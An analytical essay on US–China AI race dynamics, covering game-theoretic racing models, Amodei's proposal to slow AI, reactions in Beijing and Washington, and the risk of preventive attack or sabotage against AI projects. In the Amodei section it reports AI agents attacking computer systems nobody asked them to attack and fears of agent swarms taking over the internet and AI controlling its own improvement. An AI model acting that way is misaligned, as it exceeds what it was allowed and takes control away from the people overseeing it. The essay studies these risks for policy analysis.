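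Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb, and they became secretive and spent heavily. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely. Some of them still worried, but the United States went ahead with the test in 1945. The history fits the model, but the United States had entered the war in December 1941, which explains the secrecy and the spending at least as well.

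It is hard to say how much an advantage in resources or an early lead determines who wins an AI race. DeepSeek beat GPT-4 with about a fifth of its computing power, which suggests that resources do not determine the winner. But a government that sees AI improving steadily every few months may conclude that today's leader will win.

In an extension of the model, the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. This seems realistic for AI, since both states test powerful systems long before either has won. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, because the other's carelessness may undo them. If both states' carelessness matters equally and enmity is at its maximum, states that don't know their capabilities choose at most half as much safety as they would if only the winner's carelessness mattered, unless complete safety was already an easy choice.

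### Overestimating a rival

Armstrong and colleagues' example can be extended to include a team that misjudges its rival. Suppose the stronger team has a capability of 1.5 and its rival has 0.4, so the stronger team could win with complete safety. If it believes the rival has 1.3, it will choose a safety level of 0.2 and run an 80% risk of disaster to beat a team it could have beaten with no risk. Overestimating a rival is most dangerous when a team has a large lead but believes it is small.

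Now suppose the team makes the opposite mistake and thinks that a rival with 1.3 has only 0.4. It chooses complete safety and gets a score of 0.5. If the rival knows this, it can win with a safety level of almost 0.8, so the risk of disaster is only about 20%. In this example, underestimating a rival is much safer for the world than overestimating it, but the team that does so loses the race. A government that cares mainly about winning will therefore prefer to overestimate its rivals.

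The Manhattan Project was somewhat like this, because the Americans were ahead but thought they might be behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein's later remark that, had he known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb."

Learning that it is far behind can make a state less dangerous, because a state that cannot win has no reason to take risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which could have built nuclear weapons but chose not to join a race they had no hope of winning. North Korea was even weaker but built them anyway, a difference the researchers attribute to enmity.

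Their account of the missile gap is less convincing. They write that the United States built missiles hastily because it believed it was behind, and might not have done so with better information. But the Americans thought the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles, which should have discouraged them if states that are far behind give up. The United States also kept building after it learned that it was ahead. A race with one prize is a poor model for missiles, since a country that gets them second still benefits from them. The space race fits the model better. The United States learned from Sputnik that it was a close second, sped up, and launched its own satellite four months later.

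In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine more carefully when a state that is behind gives up. In their model, the race has many rounds, and the players may learn more about the technology in each one. A player can wait until it understands the technology better, use a modest version it already understands, or gamble on a more powerful version it does not understand.

A laggard gambles if enmity is high and it is fairly capable, because it has no other way to win. In that case, the danger falls if it catches up. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is very weak, it does not gamble, and the danger rises if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace, where runners who are level have a good chance without cheating and those far behind accept defeat, but those a little behind may take a shortcut.

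This partly contradicts Armstrong and colleagues, who find that a close race between bitter enemies is the worst kind. In their model with full information, the stronger team always wins, and the laggard matters only because its threat makes the stronger team hurry. The results differ because the laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model can win by deploying AI that it barely understands.

China resembles the runner who is a little behind. It trails by months on most measures and has capable companies, but American chip controls limit how far it can catch up by ordinary means. Russia is three to five years behind and looks more like the runner who accepts defeat, which would fit Putin's recent remarks that the newest AI guarantees nothing. Whether China would gamble depends on how bad its leaders think an American victory would be. Their public statements mostly describe it as exclusion from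 a technology rather than conquest.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can sometimes make a disaster more likely, because states then dare to use more powerful versions. With better methods of controlling AI, for example, a government might deploy a model it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory. Once the technology is safe enough, though, further safety improvements reduce the risk.

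### When would each side stop?

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a disaster is no worse for a state than losing to its bitterest enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a disaster to be worse than total defeat, and concludes that stopping can be in a state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI if it raced, and no chance if it paused.

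A safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster costs C, which can be any size. Losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything and the loser gets 0, so W measures how strongly a state believes that leadership in AI brings dominance. The side with more capability has a lead ∆, and a quantity σ measures how uncertain the technology is. (It works like Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness upside down, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to an m of 10.)

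Roussel and colleagues derive the cost of disaster at which each side would rather pause. For the front-runner, if the laggard pauses too, it is

C = (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (the front-runner's chance of losing) − 1

If the laggard races, the front-runner has more to lose by pausing, and the formula gives a higher cost. The laggard's thresholds use its own chance of losing. These are the costs at which each side would stop, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1 unless the row gives another value:

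| | Front-runner, if the laggard stops | Front-runner, if the laggard races | Laggard, if the front-runner stops | Laggard, if the front-runner races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| No lead | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Lead of 0.3 | any cost | any cost | 3.9 | 17.8 |
| Lead of 0.1, σ = 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Lead of 0.1, W = 0.7 | any cost | 2.7 | 1.7 | 9.1 |

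In the first row, the front-runner has a 73% chance of winning if both sides do the same thing. If the harm from a disaster is 2, the laggard races even if the front-runner stops, so the front-runner races as well. If the harm is 3, each would stop if the other did, but neither would stop alone. If it is 5, the front-runner stops whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to stop too.

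A longer lead makes it easier for the front-runner to stop and harder for the laggard. With a lead of 0.3 and disaster harm of 3, the front-runner pauses while the laggard keeps racing to overtake it. Uncertainty and a smaller prize both lower the laggard's thresholds for stopping, so a leader who doubts that superintelligence would bring control of the world, or that anyone knows how to build it, needs less fear of disaster to stop.

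The 15% is Roussel and colleagues' own judgement, based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The figure sets both the risk of racing and the boost from it, because the speed a state gains equals the safety it gives up. If racing carried a 5% risk instead, the boost would also be smaller. In the first row, the laggard would then stop alongside the front-runner only if the harm from a disaster reached 4.8, up from 2.8. If the front-runner raced, however, the laggard would stop at 8.0, down from 13.4.

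The model's "pause" is also unusual because one state still wins even if both pause, and it is usually the front-runner. The laggard is reluctant to pause largely because it would be agreeing to a safer race that it would probably lose. A real ban on superintelligence, under which nobody won, might appeal more to the state that is behind.

The decision depends on the value of C that leaders believe. Someone who thinks that uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone should put it far above 13 and stop regardless of what the rival does. Someone who thinks such warnings are exaggerated would put it near 0. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls, international summits and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and researchers' statements don't show what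 leaders think. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper's conclusion that self-interest can lead states to stop follows from the mathematics, but its optimism about when they will is much less well supported.

### A slowdown that keeps America ahead

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing AI development. Amodei wrote that AI had begun advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

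Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk supported the plan. But the slowdown was conditional on not letting Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips or renting them abroad.

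Fear of falling behind therefore shaped even a proposal to slow down. The condition makes sense in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a longer lead lets the front-runner be more careful. But in Roussel and colleagues' table, a longer lead also makes the laggard less willing to stop.

The condition is also hard to meet. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But most estimates put released Chinese models only four to eight months behind American ones, so the United States could not slow down by a year and stay ahead unless China slowed down too, willingly or for lack of chips. Chinese developers would lose some speed anyway, because they learn from American models, and unreleased models may make the American lead longer than it looks. Even so, the plan depends heavily on either restricting China's chip supply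 or persuading China to slow down, and restricting chips makes China harder to persuade.

Trump rejected the slowdown the next day. According to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026), he blamed very negative forces for exaggerating the dangers and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) wrote that Trump's instincts were right.

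Beijing did not welcome Anthropic's call to slow AI. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the state-backed newspaper thought Anthropic's essay only looked like a rational statement about safety. The Global Times argued that excluding China from AI innovation would make a loss of control more likely, according to TRT Haber's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that stoking fear and confrontation served nobody.

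China Daily saw Anthropic's call to slow AI development as a plan to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the newspaper compared the American companies to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The comparison was partly unfair, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did propose coordination with China, though he put it last and doubted how far it was possible. China Daily also objected to treating the race as zero-sum, with one side gaining only what the other loses, because this makes shared risks harder to manage.

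The American critics worried that China would gain if the slowdown happened and the chip controls failed. The Chinese critics worried that the controls would work, keeping China behind while the United States took its time. Neither government had reason to trust that it would get the part of the plan it wanted.

Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was also ahead. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Whatever its motives, a front-runner gains from any agreement that keeps everyone in their current positions. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

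In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei mostly asserts the danger of a Chinese lead rather than demonstrating it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better AI model would lead to military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances would no longer matter. In the models' terms, Amodei has assumed a W close to 1. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in warning that people may lose control of AI while assuming that the United States would control the AI that gave it an overwhelming advantage.

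In November, Amodei (2026) kept both halves of the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. By then the White House had recommended, in an accord on AI, something like the embedded evaluators in his plan. Such evaluators do little to reduce the United States' lead, which may be why that part of the plan was the easiest to accept.

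### Who spreads the fear

American companies were using fear of China to argue against regulation years before Amodei's essay. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper its author co-wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, traces the story to 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, appeared before the US Senate after a scandal over his company's use of personal data and warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. The investor Marc Andreessen later argued in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was China winning global dominance.

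Other companies used the story to sell things. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Figures for private investment suggest nearly the opposite. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. In January 2025, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War."

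In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Transformer reports, people around the Biden administration increasingly believed that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first country to get it would dominate permanently. In models of an AI race, these beliefs would raise nearly every parameter that makes the race more dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the same case in a widely read essay, then started an investment fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

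"Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer. US policy supports her claim, since Biden's officials used the race with China to justify export controls and the Trump administration has used it to justify removing rules. Rendall and colleagues quote Zuckerberg still asking for both kinds of policy in August 2026, with measures to speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals.

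None of this proves that the people involved were insincere. Aschenbrenner may have started his fund because he believed his essay. Officials may also have listened to experts who already shared their views, in which case the experts had little influence. Transformer discloses that its own main funder also paid for some of the research organisations it describes as shaping Biden's policy.

### Can talk of a race create one?

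Paul Scharre warned in 2019 that talk of an AI arms race could push countries into deploying unsafe systems, and Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks that Americans have largely invented the Chinese race to superintelligence. If they are right, American warnings about a Chinese race can bring one about. China's leaders might hear that the United States means to win whatever it takes, decide that being careful is too risky, and speed up, which Americans would then cite as proof that China was racing all along.

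Roussel and colleagues' model shows when this could happen. With a lead of 0.1 and a disaster's damage set at 3, each state would stop if it expected the other to stop and race if it expected the other to race. Convincing Beijing that America will race no matter what is then enough to make Beijing race. Whatever anyone says, both states race if the damage is 2 and stop if it is 5. Talk can change the outcome only when the damage is between about 2.8 and 4.3. That range widens to between 1.6 and 8.9 when the two states are exactly level, so careless talk is likely to matter more as China catches up.

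Talk could also raise W, because a government that hears for years that the winner will take everything may come to believe it. A higher W makes both sides harder to stop. This effect seems more important than the first because it does not depend on the numbers being in exactly the right range.

Those who take the race seriously reply that American rhetoric did not create the rivalry. China announced its ambitions before American companies began citing them in their lobbying. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has presented a plan to reach superintelligence that includes more than $53 billion in investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited that plan when it argued that a unilateral ban on superintelligence would give China an enormous advantage. Beijing also pushed its companies to match Anthropic's Mythos because of what the model could do, and it would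 have had that reason even without American talk of a race.

The reply is right that the two countries would compete over AI even if everyone described the rivalry as a trade dispute. But this does not justify the larger claim that one of them will win permanently, which companies and advisers have done most to spread. Just as Aschenbrenner's essay is evidence about Aschenbrenner, Wu's plan is also evidence about Alibaba, which wants customers and investors.

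Among the public, fear of losing the race seems less powerful. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. We can't tell from that figure how many would change their minds if they thought China would carry on developing it. A pollster could find out by telling a random half of the respondents that China will continue, asking everyone the same question and comparing the two groups' answers.

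Even if the United States and China stopped fearing each other, some of the race would continue. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for the same customers, so an American company that slows down loses business to another American company long before it loses anything to China.

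## When would fear of a rival's AI lead a state to attack?

In the racing models, a state that falls behind can cut corners or give up. A real government could also attack the front-runner with hackers, saboteurs or missiles. Fear alone does not explain why it would, because war is expensive and two governments that understand their situation should prefer almost any settlement to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon set out this puzzle in a 1995 article, "Rationalist Explanations for War". Most later work on preventive attack, including the work on AI, builds on his answers.

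### Why states fight when a bargain is cheaper

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, such as territory or influence over their neighbours. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses worth 0.1 from fighting. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 0.4. Many divisions do, because a war would destroy 0.2 that the two could have shared. By the same reasoning, if one state had an 80% chance of winning, it would insist on at least 0.7, and its opponent should settle for as little as 0.1.

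Fearon asked why states fail to find such a division, even when their leaders are rational and bear the costs of war themselves. He thought that stakes nobody can divide, such as a holy place, rarely explain a war, because states can usually compensate each other with something else. His two main answers were private information and the commitment problem.

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or aims and the other side does not. Suppose the first state believes it has a 70% chance of winning, while the second believes its own chance is 60%. The first will not accept a share below 0.6 and the second will not accept one below 0.5, and these add up to 1.1, which is more than there is to divide. They could tell each other what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, as Khrushchev did when he boasted about his missile factories, so neither has much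 reason to believe the other.

AI also gives states a reason to hide their strength. A government that proves it can break into a rival's power grid shows the rival which vulnerabilities to fix, so it may be unable to convince the rival of its strength without losing some of that strength. Rendall and colleagues add that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

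In principle, better information would prevent wars of this kind, but it does not help with the commitment problem, which can cause a war even between states that know each other's strength exactly.

### The promise a stronger rival cannot make

A state faces a commitment problem when it cannot make a believable promise not to use its future power against another state. Suppose that one of the two evenly matched states from before, the rival, will have powerful AI in four years. The two states are now dividing benefits that arrive over twenty years. To keep the peace until the AI arrives, the rival can concede at most the first four years' benefits, which are worth 0.2 of the total. The other state's share of the remaining 0.8 will depend on how well it could fight once the rival has AI. If it went to war at that point, its losses from the fighting would equal a tenth of the remaining benefits.

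Attacking now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40 to the other state. If it expects its chance of winning to fall to 40%, waiting is worth up to 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.44, so it waits. If it expects its chance to fall to 10%, a later war would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so the rival would have no reason to concede anything. Waiting is then worth at most 0.20, so the state attacks.

Both sides lose from this war. The rival can expect 0.40 from fighting, so it would promise the other state a permanent 0.45 of everything and keep 0.55. But once the rival has its AI, nothing will oblige it to keep this promise, and both sides know this in advance. Even if the rival's present leaders are not hostile and sincerely intend to keep the promise, they may be unable to bind their successors.

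In practice, no leader knows what a rival's AI will do. Let s be the probability that the state's chance of winning falls to 10%, and suppose that this chance otherwise stays at 50%. Waiting is worth 0.20 × s + 0.52 × (1 − s), or 0.52 − 0.32s. Once s exceeds 0.375, this is less than the 0.40 that attacking is worth, so the state attacks. In effect, s measures how strongly a leader believes that leadership in AI brings dominance. An attack can therefore be worthwhile even if the leader thinks this is less likely than not.

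The threshold rises with the cost of war:

| Cost of war | Value of attacking now | The state attacks if s is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 58% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 75% |
| More than 0.3 | Less than 0.20 | It never attacks |

If war costs more than 0.3, even a state that expects to be helpless later prefers the 0.2 it can get in the meantime.

How soon the AI arrives also matters. If it took nine years, the rival could concede 0.45 before then, and the state would wait however bad its later prospects were. The state would also wait if its chance of winning now were below 30%, because attacking would then be worth less than 0.20. A preventive attack is therefore most tempting when a leader expects a large and sudden loss of power and thinks he can prevent it with little damage to his own state.

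### If AI is worth racing for, is it worth attacking over?

Americans who want to race for superintelligence usually argue that whoever has it first will dominate. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, turn this argument against the race. It assumes that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. But if China's government also understands it, China will see an American project as a threat to its existence and may attack the data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. (Katzke and Futerman call such an attack pre-emptive, but it would be preventive in the strict sense.)

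They allow three exceptions. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, though this contradicts the assumption that governments understand it. The United States might keep its project secret, though they think this is probably impossible for such a large project. Or China might believe it could still win the race, but in that case the race is close and the United States cannot count on winning.

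The last exception fits the present fairly well, since China is only months behind and a government that hopes to catch up has little reason to attack. This is a problem for Amodei's plan, which relies on chip controls, because the better the controls worked, the less hope China would have of catching up by ordinary means.

Katzke and Futerman show that people who want to race to build superintelligence cannot consistently ignore the danger of attack, but they do not show that an attack is likely, because they assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. They also set demanding conditions for that advantage. Superintelligence would have to increase military power so suddenly that rivals could not keep up, and it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. An official who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy can accept their reasoning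 and still see no reason to worry.

### How much risk of nuclear war would a leader accept?

The United States, China and Russia can all retaliate with nuclear weapons, so their losses in an all-out war would far exceed 0.3 of the value of anything they might be fighting over. An attacker would have to hope that a limited strike stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman think an adversary might take that risk. They argue that full-scale American retaliation would threaten a state about as much as an American superintelligence would, but is not certain to follow a strike.

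In the worked example, the decision to strike depends heavily on that comparison. Suppose a leader is sure that the rival's AI will cut his chance of winning to 10%, so that waiting is worth 0.20 and a strike that stays limited is worth 0.40. If he thinks nuclear war is no worse than losing everything to the rival, he should strike as long as the risk of nuclear war is below 50%. That threshold falls to about 2% if he thinks nuclear war is worse by ten times the whole stake.

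Most people would probably much rather live under foreign influence than see their cities destroyed. A ruler may weigh the two differently, because he could lose his office and perhaps his life under foreign domination. China's security minister included a threat to the Communist Party's rule in his list of AI's dangers. That threat is much less serious than a threat to the survival of the Chinese people, and a leader who confuses the two will accept far too much risk.

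Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, but they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

### Why the front-runner may be the likelier attacker

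Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask the same question about AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper. They identify variables that affect the risk of preventive war and use them to analyze three scenarios. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

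The worked example suggests why this could be true, even though a laggard has more to fear. Suppose a state already has AGI and an 80% chance of winning a war, and its chance would fall to 50% if its rival also got AGI. Attacking now is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70. If the rival is sure to catch up, waiting is worth at most 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.52. The state should attack if it thinks the rival has more than a 25% chance of catching up, whereas the threshold for the evenly matched state in the earlier example was a 37.5% chance of disaster. A state with AGI also knows something about what AGI can do, while a laggard has to act on a forecast.

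The historical record only partly supports the idea that a front-runner would attack to keep its lead. Some Americans called for a preventive war against the Soviet Union while only the United States had atomic bombs, but their government did not start one. A front-runner can also try to keep its lead without attacking. The United States already uses chip controls for this purpose, and no state has gone to war over them.

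The conclusion depends heavily on what leaders believe. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses a later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, in his newsletter Import AI. His answer to whether the AI race will make war more likely is "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". He writes that this creates a dilemma for people who work on AI policy, because convincing leaders that AI will transform the world may raise the odds of an attack, but leaders who have heard nothing about it will be unprepared when it arrives.

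So ignorance may have been protecting the world from preventive war, just as it reduces recklessness in some of the racing models. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to attack over it but also less likely to take precautions. Judging by what Burnham and Bessent now say in public, that protection is probably weakening.

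### Sabotage instead of war

A frightened government might choose sabotage over war. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, predicted with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that states would sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes MAIM as a system in which states respond with preventive sabotage to any state's aggressive bid for dominance in AI. The sabotage could start with hackers covertly spoiling a model's training and escalate to missile strikes on data centres.

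Schmidt and Wang had both urged Washington to spend more on AI to stay ahead of China. They and Hendrycks argue that an American attempt to get too far ahead would provoke an attack. All three also think the threat of sabotage is useful because it would discourage any state from rushing to superintelligence.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the prediction from the recommendation and breaks the prediction into three claims. For simplicity, the United States is the front-runner and China the saboteur. The percentages are Delaney's own estimates, and the second and third assume that the claims before them are true:

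1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that the prediction comes true. The same estimates imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which could start a war. Both figures are rough because, as Delaney admits, the claims affect each other. For example, China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation.

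The first claim holds only if American AI advances neither too fast nor too slowly. If it improved very suddenly, China might not notice in time, and if it improved slowly, China could keep up and would have no need to attack. Delaney thinks an advance over months or years would give China time to react. But influential people in China are more inclined than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If the Chinese skeptics are wrong, China may wait too long to attack.

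Critics have focused on the second claim. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats three objections he made with his RAND colleagues Rehman and Mueller: the threat of sabotage is not credible, intelligence about a rival's AI is unreliable, and no clear threshold exists for an attack.

The lack of a threshold seems the most serious of these objections. AI improves gradually, without a clear event like a nuclear launch for a government to detect. Delaney points out that the United States could add computing power a little at a time, without giving China an obvious moment to intervene. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) also warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither a distinct event nor visible to outsiders.

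Delaney reports two replies. The first is that vague limits can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for NATO to shoot it down, but it would take more liberties if it knew that NATO would never do so. The second is that China would start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show the Americans its limits before anyone fired a missile. The first reply is sound, but the second is rather optimistic, because a government whose data centre has just burned down has to guess whether the attack was a warning or the start of a war.

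Sabotage is harder to justify when intelligence is unreliable, and governments know least about unreleased models, which are the ones a saboteur would most want to stop. A missile meant for a superintelligence project might instead hit a data center that runs customer service chatbots.

It is also unclear whether sabotage would work. Delaney notes that most AI computing power is concentrated in places that are fairly easy to attack, but developers could move it underground or spread training across many sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI industry more resilient, so that rivals would gain less by attacking it. Mutual sabotage requires nearly the opposite, since threats to a project can deter a government only if others can damage that project.

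Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot compete in any other way. But so far, Putin has responded to Russia's weakness almost entirely with domestic measures.

Some sabotage seems likely if fear of AI grows, because states already hack each other constantly and usually get away with it. But delaying a determined American AI effort by six months would take much more than ordinary hacking, and the attacks most likely to succeed are also the most likely to start a war.

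### Games of sabotage

Critics and defenders of mutual sabotage disagree about how frightened governments would behave, and nobody has seen governments in this position. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) therefore introduces Breakwater, a game RAND built about attacks by the United States or China on the other's AI industry. These attacks could involve armed force, cyberattacks or other means beyond normal peacetime statecraft. An attacker might want to secure its own lead or stop its rival from reaching AGI first.

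The researchers want to know when competitors resort to preventive action, what makes their rivalry more or less stable, and how beliefs about the speed and direction of AI progress change the risks competitors will take. In April 2026 they published "initial observations and hypotheses" from early plays of the game.

Wargames are well suited to testing how beliefs about AI affect decisions to attack. Researchers could tell one group of players that AGI is two years away and another that it is ten years away, then see which group attacks more often. Historical cases don't allow this comparison. However, players know that nobody will die if they choose badly, so a game can show which beliefs make attacking more tempting but not how often real leaders would attack.

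RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the rivalry mathematically, starting with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. In RAND's version, cooperation between the United States and China brings the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. The possibility of "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes each makes the rivalry less stable. The effect of repeated rounds is unexpected, because repetition usually makes cooperation easier by letting players punish cheating. One possible explanation is that players can't rely on punishment if one side may soon be too strong to punish.

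Katzke and Futerman think the race for superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead, in which each state prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too. They are modelling racing rather than sabotage, but the two games differ in the same way for either choice. These invented scores show how one state might rank the outcomes, with 4 the best:

| | Both hold back | Only this state acts | Both act | Only the rival acts |
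|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Trust dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The disagreement is about what a state should do when its rival holds back in the AI race. The state should take advantage if winning would bring lasting control of the world, but it should hold back too if winning might mean losing control of the AI or provoking an attack. A leader's view of the dangers of AI may therefore matter as much as their view of the rival.

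### Washington and the Chinese bomb

In 1963 and 1964, US officials seriously debated whether to destroy China's most important technology project, its nuclear programme, before it produced a bomb.

President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be a grave danger. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials studied options including air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

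After Kennedy's death, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against an attack. He expected a Chinese bomb to change the balance of power very little, because the United States would remain far stronger and China would have good reason to be careful. He also warned that the Americans might not find every important site, and that an attack would probably only delay China's program while causing serious political damage.

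On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson met his senior advisers, who preferred letting China test a bomb to attacking it unprovoked. They agreed to consider striking China's nuclear sites if the United States were at war with China for some other reason. They remained interested in joint action with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador was no more encouraging than Khrushchev had been. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

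The United States misunderstood the Chinese nuclear programme it had considered destroying. In late August, American intelligence analysts predicted that China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year. They also expected the first bomb to use plutonium, but fallout from the test showed that it used uranium. Air strikes planned on that assumption might not have targeted the most important plant.

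In the terms of the worked example, Robert Johnson thought the shift in power would be small and that an attack would have serious drawbacks and might not work. Kennedy seems to have expected a much larger shift. Their disagreement is good evidence that a leader's beliefs matter, since both men were judging the same programme. Nobody knows, though, whether Kennedy would have ordered an attack. Johnson was right that China would not become reckless with its bomb, and President Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972.

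Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. When President Johnson rejected an attack on China's nuclear programme in 1964, China could not have hit the United States with a nuclear weapon either. It can now, so an attack on Chinese AI would be far more dangerous. But the motive to attack could also be stronger, because people who expect superintelligence expect it to shift power much further than one country's bomb could.

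A similar debate about AI has begun in Washington. CNAS's report on AGI, published in August 2026, recommends that officials rehearse when and how the United States might act against a Chinese AGI project. Jacob Stokes, the former White House official who wrote it, thinks the options should include military strikes on Chinese data centres. The arms analyst William Hartung objected that such strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers over what the data centres might do in future.

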